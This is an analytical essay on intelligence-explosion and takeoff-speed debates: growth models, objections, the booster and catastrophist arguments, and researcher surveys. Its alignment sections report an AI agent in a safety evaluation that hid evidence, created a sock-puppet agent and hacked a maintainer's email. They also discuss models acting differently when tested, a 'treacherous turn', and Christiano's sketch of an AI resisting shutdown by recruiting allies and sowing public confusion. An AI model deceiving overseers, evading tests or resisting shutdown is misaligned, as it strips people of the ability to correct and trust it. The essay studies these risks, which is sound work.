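Ord thinks it very unlikely that they will. Some rounds, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, take seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology takes decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth will start at a steady, human speed and accelerate as AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter. It would then settle at a much faster steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

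This result does not guarantee a gentle takeoff. Growth can be faster than any exponential without having a vertical asymptote, and the middle of Ord's trajectory could overwhelm any institution that had to respond to it. The result does weaken one kind of evidence for runaway progress. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, those numbers would fit a curve that never reaches infinity, though many people would take them as the start of one that does. To know more, outsiders would need to see the generation times, and Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report them.

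### Three loops

AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two slower loops. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, AI and robots build more chip factories and do the mining and construction these require. The table gives the estimates for each loop on its own, which Davidson et al. call very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement before physical limits |
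|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: months | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making a stock of new chips: many months | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 10^5-fold |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the returns are about 1 before anybody improves the design, and any improvement raises them. Returns in software aren't guaranteed to reach even 1. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and at 90 per cent for all three loops. These estimates leave out regulation and war, either of which could stop a factory from being built.

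Proving that r for software is below 1 therefore rules out only the most sudden kind of explosion. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual version in which improvements in software and chip design are not enough on their own. Progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over the years as automated industry expands. In a bumpier version, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until industry expands. They consider Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would take minutes, hours or days, very unlikely, mainly because chips are limited and models take months to train.

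### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, who gives the most thorough critique of these growth assumptions, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and doubts only that they would then far surpass it.

Thorstad argues first that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and points out that the easy ideas are still gone when a machine takes over the research.

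The growth model already includes this effect as β, so the question is how strong it is. Thorstad's leading example suggests that it can be weaker than it sounds. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity kept doubling every two years although semiconductor research became 18 times less productive. Research effort must therefore have grown about 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times. That makes r roughly 5, which matches the figure that Davidson and colleagues give for computing power per dollar. Both figures count spending on equipment as well as on thinking, so the returns to thinking alone would be lower. Still, r stayed well above 1 even as chip ideas became much harder to find. This didn't lead to an explosion because people were doing the research, and better chips didn't increase the number of people.

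The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth stays as it was, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. The best reply is that the last tenth may keep shrinking. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research effort cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. But that figure comes from software and research tasks with measured completion times, and work that is hard to time or score may take longer to automate. The objection also allows a tenfold speed-up, which most people would find dramatic.

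Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Nobody in this debate denies that limits exist, so the question is how far away they are. Davidson and Houlden think that after AI takes over the research, software efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. Their range is so wide that it is little more than an informed guess. Ord warns that an explosion could stall much earlier, for example because the training data lack what the AI needs to learn.

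Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Ord replies that strength in chess and Go is measured in Elo points, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is also an exponential rise in the odds. Whether progress looks linear can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it. This doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially, because the odds are no more natural a scale than the points. Ord's reply also doesn't cover weather forecasts, which aren't measured in Elo.

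The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. He supported this by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were still available. It provides no evidence about whether growth would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

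The estimates of r are much better evidence than Chalmers had, but they share this weakness. They cover a few years in which humans did nearly all the research, while the forecast holds only if r stays above 1 as software improves a thousandfold or more under quite different conditions. Thorstad's paper justifies treating a confident forecast of an explosion as unproven, though it doesn't show that one won't happen.

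### How fast is slow?

Paul Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that does not require measuring intelligence. Under it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a long dispute between the two men, notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of slightly less than 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes 19 per cent a year, so the "slow" outcome includes several years of growth more than six times as fast as today's.

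A slow takeoff can also look sudden to people living through it, as a calculation based on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose that AI can do any human job, that human output stays level at 100, and that AI's output triples every year. Four years before AI matches human output, it adds slightly more than 1 to the total. Over the next four years the whole economy grows by about 2 per cent, 7 per cent, 20 per cent and 50 per cent. With a little human growth on top, it has doubled in four years. It doubles again in the fifth year alone, and the takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling came first. Yet for the first two years the growth figures would look like a strong recovery, and a government that waited for them to become alarming would have about two years left before AI matched human output.

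"Slow" also has other meanings. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists Christiano's test alongside Bostrom's definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one months or years. The economy in the example above would be slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom, so two people who say they expect a slow takeoff may have very different timescales in mind.

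Christiano expected a slow takeoff because useful inventions usually have slightly less useful predecessors. AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement" should come before AI that is great at it, and should already be speeding up the economy. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky doubts that the warning would show up in economic statistics. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars are good enough, and an AI with plans of its own might hide how capable it had become. He also expects a jump in the technology itself, as there was with the atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker version a year earlier.

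Christiano's test therefore measures how quickly AI changes the economy, and those changes may come well after the improvements in AI. A laboratory could go through several of Ord's rounds of self-improvement before they had any effect on world output.

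## Two arguments from the same premise

Boosters and catastrophists who expect an intelligence explosion agree about most of what would happen in one. Their arguments have five steps in common:

1. AI takes over AI research.
2. AI progress then speeds up sharply.
3. The result is AI far more capable than any human.
4. Such AI quickly brings great wealth and power.
5. Whoever leads at that moment gains an enormous advantage.

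Then they part:

| Step | Booster | Catastrophist |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The AI will do what its owner wants. | Nobody can yet make such AI do what its owner wants. |
| 7 | The leader will keep the gains or spread them. | After the first failure there is no second try. |
| Conclusion | Build it quickly, before someone worse does. | Don't build it until someone knows how to control it. |

The two versions of step 6 are compatible. The catastrophist's is about today and the booster's is about the day superintelligence arrives, so people can accept both if they expect someone to solve the problem in between, as several of the best-known writers on the subject do.

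### A hundred million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the fullest version of the shared steps in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that by 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory in 2024. He expects this workforce to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, making algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient. He calls this conservative because it assumes that a million times more research effort makes progress only ten times as fast.

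AI could automate AI research without first automating other work or needing robots. Aschenbrenner points out that AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results, all on a computer.

Aschenbrenner agrees that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be much harder to automate than the rest, but thinks this would cause a delay of only a couple of years. He sketches a schedule in which AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by 3 times or more a year later, and by 10 times in 2028 or 2029. The schedule has held up so far. In November 2026 the research organisation METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and Williams reports that most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI itself. But a tenfold speed-up, unlike a doubling, may not be possible while people still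 do the hardest tenth of the work.

Aschenbrenner credits the best argument against acceleration to a friend, James Bradbury. Universities employ at least tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, while the frontier laboratories had perhaps a thousand people doing the relevant work. If adding researchers sped up progress so much, the academics should be contributing far more than they do. Bradbury attributes the shortfall to a lack of chips, and 100 million AI researchers sharing one laboratory's chips would have the same problem.

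Aschenbrenner answers that most academics were working on other subjects, don't know the laboratories' unpublished methods and can't think at 100 times human speed. These are good reasons to think the academics are a poor comparison, but they don't show that AI researchers could manage without more chips. He concedes that chips are probably the most important bottleneck, but finds it hard to believe that so many brilliant researchers couldn't use the same chips ten times as well. His most concrete evidence is informal. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would cut the computing power used on most projects by a factor of three to ten, which puts the tenfold speed-up at the top of their range.

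He also argues that the returns to research are high enough to keep the process going. Algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while a laboratory's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. That implies an r of 2, slightly above the highest of the other researchers' central estimates. This estimate leaves out the growth in chips over the same years.

Some people doubt that AI could far exceed humans even if it did all the research. They argue that superior technology has always taken many people and many generations, so no single AI could build something better than itself. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) replies with the example of Go. People refined their play over many generations, and DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed them in days by playing against itself.

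Go is an unusually favourable example because a program can play millions of games quickly and the result of each is clear. An AI learning to persuade voters or run a factory has to wait to see how the voters respond or how the factory performs. AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, which are more like Go because a computer can check much of the work. It is therefore easier to believe that AI will far exceed humans at research than at everything.

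### Cowen's bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that AI will become very capable but doubts that it will quickly make the world rich. In a 2026 talk, *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits*, he calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. But he expects that, because of human bottlenecks, it will raise economic growth only from 2 per cent a year to about 2.5.

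Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, starts from cost disease. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and take up a smaller share of people's spending, while the parts that improve slowly take up a larger share. If AI made software and legal advice almost free, most spending would go on sectors like nursing, building and local government, and the economy could then grow only as fast as those sectors did. Cowen thinks many of them, especially those that governments run or subsidise, will adopt AI late or use it badly.

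In *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen argues that the stronger AI becomes, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". His examples are energy, regulation, data, slow institutions and human stupidity.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner had doubted almost the same figures, writing that growth probably wouldn't just rise from 2 per cent to 2.5 and could reach 30 per cent or more. Over ten years, growth of 2.5 per cent a year makes an economy 28 per cent larger, while growth of 30 per cent a year makes it nearly 14 times as large.

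He accepts the economists' model for the economy as a whole and expects people to go on getting ordinary haircuts during the explosion. But he argues that the explosion starts in AI research, a small sector with few such bottlenecks. Superintelligent AI would then solve robotics and automate other work wherever people allowed it. Regulators might insist on human doctors and lawyers for years, but no country could safely keep such rules for its weapons factories while its rivals dropped theirs.

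This reply works better for claims about power than for claims about wealth. An army can adopt AI without waiting for hospitals to do so, and a hostile AI that breaks into military computers doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Cowen could therefore be right about growth while the catastrophists are right about the danger. His argument is a bigger problem for boosters who expect enormous profits, because many of the customers would have to come from the slow sectors.

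Amodei seems to accept part of Cowen's point, since he expects offices to change more slowly than the technology. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years but would take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

Cost disease is a reason to expect growth to lag behind AI, but it doesn't establish by how much, so Cowen's estimate is weaker than his argument. In late 2024 he was already predicting an extra half a percentage point of growth, and AI has advanced a great deal since. He can consistently keep that estimate because he thinks AI's abilities were never what held growth back. But then only growth figures could prove him wrong, however impressive new models are, and those figures might arrive late.

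### What a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the speed of takeoff affects how likely one project is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower all rivals. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish its takeoff before the next one starts. If it lasts years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead.

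In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to try to show how long a lead would have to be. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

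If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at the ordinary pace, as much as the coalition had. If AI only doubled the pace, the same lead would equal four to six years, a gap that has often existed between great powers. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive only in a rapid intelligence explosion.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence about a rival that could retaliate. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, that tiny drones could sabotage missiles in their silos, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. None of this is physically impossible, but all of it would have to work almost perfectly, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

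A rival could also act first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which saw a competitor about to gain such an advantage would sabotage the project. It might also steal the technology. Aschenbrenner himself warns that Chinese spies could easily copy the American laboratories' methods or trained models. If he is right, the leader's advantage could disappear when it mattered most, which is why he wants the laboratories locked down.

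### The race from the winning side

People who expect a winner-takes-all AI race and people who expect AI to cause extinction agree about how powerful superintelligence would be, though their views sound opposed. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines, which makes this agreement easy to see.

| | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
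|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI research soon run away? | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Could superintelligence overpower any state? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Will its owners keep control? | Yes | No | Generally yes |
| Outcome | One country or group rules the rest | Humans die out or permanently lose power | AI does much of today's work, but states and markets survive |

The dominance and extinction columns differ only in who is in control, and therefore in the outcome. Amadori and colleagues write that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon, including believers in dominance, expect that nobody could control it without first solving alignment. Believers in dominance are optimistic that somebody will solve alignment in time.

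Aschenbrenner writes that whoever controls superintelligence could probably overthrow the United States government. Superintelligence could hack military and election systems, persuade generals and voters, and design a biological weapon, then pay someone in bitcoin to make it. Hastings-Woodhouse's list of ways AI might drive humanity extinct includes cyberattacks, manipulation, new viruses and hijacked nuclear weapons. The lists differ mainly in who gives the orders. Anyone who believes that superintelligence could defeat every foreign army must also believe that it could defeat its owner's army, and can rely only on the owner's control to prevent that.

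The authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company, so they have a reason to present the race as half of an argument for stopping. That doesn't affect the comparison, which anyone can check against Aschenbrenner. Their third category is less convincing because it groups LeCun, who expects slow progress, with essays in which Altman and Amodei predict that AI will do most jobs. The doctrines are more useful for sorting arguments than for sorting people, since Amodei appears under all three. His hopeful essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is listed under replacement, his essay on export controls under dominance, and his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse, under extinction.

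### Who gets the gains

The booster's version ends with the leader capturing the gains or spreading them. In his January 2025 essay "Reflections", which Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build human-level general AI and was turning its attention to superintelligence. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the remaining tasks were first to solve alignment, then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

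Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most detailed account of what people might gain from AI. It describes AI that prevents or cures most diseases and helps double the human lifespan.

Neither man thinks the money would spread by itself. Both have said that demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances, and Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed taxing capital instead of labour and paying everyone an income. A government would therefore have to choose to share the gains. Amadori and colleagues describe Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that it might not. Rulers of oil-rich countries can live off the oil and have less need for an educated, productive population, so they often invest less in one. Owners of AI that does all the work would need other people even less.

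A democracy might also win the race and then lose power to whoever inside it controlled the AI. Amadori and colleagues call this a "snap coup", and a single engineer with a hidden back door might be able to carry one out. The booster's argument depends on the AI obeying its owner and on the owner being someone everyone else can accept.

### Why control might fail

Laboratories align their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Aschenbrenner explains in *Superalignment* why he expects this to stop working. A superhuman AI might write a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a security flaw, so training couldn't reward safe code and penalise dangerous code.

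An AI can also have the wrong motives for giving answers that people rate highly. Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that getting an AI to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Christiano gave an example at the same event, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

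The example is good evidence that an AI can learn to deceive people to finish a task. It is weaker evidence that an AI would want to take over, since this agent was working on a challenge people had set it. But an AI trained to finish tasks by any means could be dangerous even without ambitions of its own.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the general argument that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AI off. An AI with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to stop behaving well once it is strong. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn".

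Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built on this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI through training and don't design its inner workings. Training rewards behaviour, and the drives that produce good behaviour in training may produce something quite different later. They mainly compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. People can understand what evolution selected them for without caring about it, and a superintelligence could treat its makers' wishes the same way.

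The book's other main claim is that alignment has to work the first time. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but in this case they can practise only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, and their methods must then work on AI strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs.

The comparison with evolution leaves out that AI developers can test a model thousands of times, study its internal workings and train it again, whereas evolution could not look ahead, inspect a brain or correct a drive that was going wrong. How much this helps depends on whether the tests show how the model will behave in real use. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust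 their behaviour.

An AI with somewhat wrong goals would also not necessarily kill everyone. It would have to pursue those goals consistently and on a huge scale, and its many copies would have to work together. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would meet both conditions. The mixture of habits in today's models doesn't settle whether they are right. The book gives good reasons to think that control could fail, but its title expresses far more confidence than those reasons support.

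### Christiano's warning

Christiano reaches an alarming conclusion with an argument that requires less certainty. When he announced in September that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit foundation, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) noted that he had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. In November he began the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

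Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover at length. AI systems would pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but even if nobody did, he would consider it the end of human self-determination. If companies develop AI as fast as they can, he thinks a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip".

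He gave figures for the next year in an interview a few days later, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). If nobody slows down, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go at full speed. If only superintelligence could take over, even a 10 per cent risk at full speed would mean that humans lose control in at least three out of ten cases in which it arrives. Most of his alarm therefore comes from how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be if it appeared soon, though he thinks it probably won't appear within the year.

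He also described how an AI could resist being shut down. It could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims off against one another. If a government tried to intervene, the AI could confuse the public about whether the real problem was the AI, the government or the technology companies. None of this requires new weapons, so the bottlenecks that would slow robot factories offer little protection.

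These are one expert's judgements rather than experimental results. They deserve some weight because Christiano knows the laboratories well and used to be more hopeful. He could still be wrong about the speed, for the same reasons Aschenbrenner could.

### Holding both arguments

Amodei and Aschenbrenner each make both the booster's case and the catastrophist's. In a passage that Lockwood quotes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor on its own. He warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions could handle it. Yet in an earlier essay on export controls, he suggested that AI that helps make smarter AI could give the United States a lasting lead over China.

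"I am not a doomer," Aschenbrenner writes in his chapter on alignment. A few pages later he imagines companies rushing through an intelligence explosion with safety tests they don't understand and a rival close behind, and admits that "it sounds terrifying". He calls alignment unsolved but solvable, and his plan for solving it relies heavily on AI.

Aschenbrenner notes that people can often judge work they couldn't have produced, and that AI assistants can point them to the suspicious parts. He and his colleagues at OpenAI also tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, using a small model in place of the human. The large model outperformed its supervisor but did not reach its full ability. He hopes methods like these will be enough to align AI slightly beyond human level, which would then work out how to align its successors. He acknowledges that the plan has a weak point,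 because people would be trusting an AI's research into whether AI can be trusted.

Christiano has a similar hope but is less optimistic. He thinks that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of controlling superintelligence, and that AI may have to find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

They disagree on what to do before then. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get well ahead so that it can use part of its lead to work on safety. A lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let it stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. He dismisses a treaty as fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break out of it and win.

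Christiano wants the laboratories to pause progress on algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence partway through the intelligence explosion, and an American laboratory could no longer slow down even if it saw its models going wrong. Aschenbrenner fears theft just as much. But if China succeeds, every month of American progress also helps China, and racing ahead gives the laboratories no extra time for safety. On this point Christiano has the better argument, at least until the laboratories are secure enough to protect a lead.

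### Which steps need speed

Several steps in both arguments would hold even if superintelligence took decades to arrive.

| Step | Does it need fast progress? |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | No |
| Progress speeds up sharply | Yes, by definition |
| AI far exceeds humans | No, though acceleration would bring this sooner |
| Great wealth and power follow | Only if they must follow quickly |
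| The leader gains an enormous advantage | Mostly yes, because faster progress makes each month of lead worth more |
| Booster: the AI obeys its owner | No, and speed makes this harder |
| Booster: the leader keeps or spreads the gains | Keeping them needs a lasting lead, but spreading them doesn't |
| Catastrophist: nobody can yet control such AI | No, but superintelligence must arrive before a solution does |
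| Catastrophist: there is no second try | No, but speed leaves less time to practise |

The last row is the least obvious. However fast AI progresses, some system will be the first that could overpower humanity if it tried. If progress is slow, that system will closely resemble others that people have used and studied for years. If progress is fast, Aschenbrenner expects less than a year between systems that current methods can align and systems that they can't, and the first serious failure might be a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise thinks that AI smarter than humans could threaten humanity's existence even without rapid self-improvement, but that an intelligence explosion would make disaster more likely.

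Speed therefore both strengthens and weakens the booster's argument. The faster AI improves, the more a lead is worth, but the less time its holder has to make sure that the AI will obey. A pause also loses more ground. At ten times the normal pace, a rival that kept going would make the equivalent of five years of progress while a country paused for six months to check its AI.

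## Whether the two camps really hold the same belief

Amodei and Aschenbrenner each accept the premise and express both the hope and the fear. Several critics of the AI industry claim much more broadly that boosters and catastrophists in general hold versions of the same view.

### The charge

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that both camps treat all-powerful AI as inevitable and exaggerate what today's software can do. On this view, catastrophists help boosters market AI, because warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power.

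O'Sullivan (2025) makes a similar argument about power in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine. He calls the warnings of Altman and Musk "politics masked as predictions", because both men warn about AI while racing to build it. In his view, talk of a hypothetical catastrophe turns them into humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and very little regulation. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to existing harms, such as algorithms that dictate a warehouse worker's every movement.

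O'Sullivan's examples support only part of this. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on the makers of very large models, and a British taskforce that focused on extreme risks. Both are evidence that governments turned their attention to future systems. But the order required AI companies to give the government technical information and show that their models were safe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such talk wins them minimal regulation.

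The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres concentrate on ancestry. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to enhance people through technology
- extropianism and cosmism, which want to settle space and create minds very different from ours
- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- rationalism and effective altruism
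- longtermism, which gives great weight in ethics to the far future.

According to Fisher and Severini's summary in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Gebru and Torres think techno-optimism rests less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

### What a common premise proves

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything, but their quarrel makes sense only because they agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief that voters should choose their leaders would be immediately obvious to a medieval peasant.

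Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to settle space or live forever. The list of four common assumptions also omits the one that matters most here, that AI will improve itself in a runaway loop. A person can agree with all four and still doubt this, so the list is better evidence that the two camps' ideas share an origin than that the camps make the same forecast.

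A premise that both camps hold may still be true. In the 1950s, generals who wanted more hydrogen bombs and campaigners who wanted none agreed that a single bomb could destroy a city. They were right, and the profits of the companies that built the bombs didn't affect whether the claim was true. But agreement is weaker evidence when both sides got the idea from the same source. Two people who took an idea from the same book haven't confirmed it independently, so agreement between rivals about an intelligence explosion is weaker evidence than it seems.

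People can also agree on a policy while rejecting each other's reasons. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause too.

### Boosters who don't believe in superintelligence

The critics' charge assumes that boosters believe in superintelligence, but the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024) that most of them don't. He accepts that a handful of true accelerationists may exist, but describes the great majority of the catastrophists' opponents as "superintelligence skeptics". Some of them think AI is a bubble. Others welcome it as a chance to make money from start-ups, just as they welcomed smartphones or cryptocurrency. Yglesias calls them all "normalizers", because they have the same arguments about AI as about any other Silicon Valley product. The computer scientists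 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since named this outlook "AI as normal technology".

If Yglesias is right, much of the booster camp does not share the catastrophists' belief. He offers an impression rather than a count, but Huang, who talks about ordinary engineering and product testing, fits the description well. So do the Chinese companies that a professor from China described to interviewers in 2025 as "very application oriented" and interested in making money from AI rather than taking over the world.

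Like Yglesias, Fisher and Severini place the main divide between people who expect general AI to change society profoundly ("transformationalists") and people who don't ("skeptics"). They point out that people have to decide whether to expect such a change before they can argue about whether it will be good or bad. Hinton has said that the hopeful and the fearful differ in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". On that account, his forecast is closer to Altman's than to Huang's.

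Fisher and Severini also find that the two groups often interpret the same history differently. Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over and grows faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A sceptic can look at the same levelling off and expect AI to stall. This disagreement is about technologies nobody has invented yet, so more technical knowledge about today's models wouldn't settle it.

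Transformationalists also differ in how sure they are. Vinge and Kurzweil treated the transformation as inevitable. Bostrom called it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible. Two people can therefore accept the same claims about the future and still act very differently if one puts the odds at 95 per cent and the other at 20.

### What researchers believe

Smith, who published Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) on his blog, says in his introduction to it that belief in a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety people. The best-known data on researchers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey sent in autumn 2023 to people who had recently published at six leading venues. About 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, replied.

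A random subset of 299 respondents considered an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct. Other subsets of similar size estimated what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers, which have hardly changed since the first survey in 2016.

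| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an explosion broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Will progress be explosive within 2 years of such machines? | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Within 30 years? | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans within 2 years of such machines? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Within 30 years? | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The first and second rows cover different questions, although the answers in the first look more favourable to the explosion. The argument in the first row is only that feedback "could" speed up progress, so a respondent could call it correct while thinking that the speed-up probably won't happen. When asked for a forecast, the median researcher gave a sudden acceleration a 20% chance.

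All five questions also concern what happens after AI has matched humans. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of reaching that point by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Most respondents were therefore far from believing that an explosion was imminent, even if they found one plausible eventually.

Grace and colleagues asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen only half as much, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. Someone who believes this has good reason to doubt that millions of AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without more chips. But the answers are noisy, and so many people chose 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

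Answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. Respondents asked when machines could do every *task* put the even-odds date at 2047, while those asked about every *occupation* put it at 2116, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the questions about extinction for a similar reason. The figures show that researchers were divided, but they are too imprecise to establish that the true median is 20 per cent rather than 10 or 35.

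### Hope and fear in the same person

If one premise supports both camps, people who expect wonderful results from AI should often think terrible ones are possible too, and many do. In the 2023 survey, 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes. Among the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, almost half still put the chance of something as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

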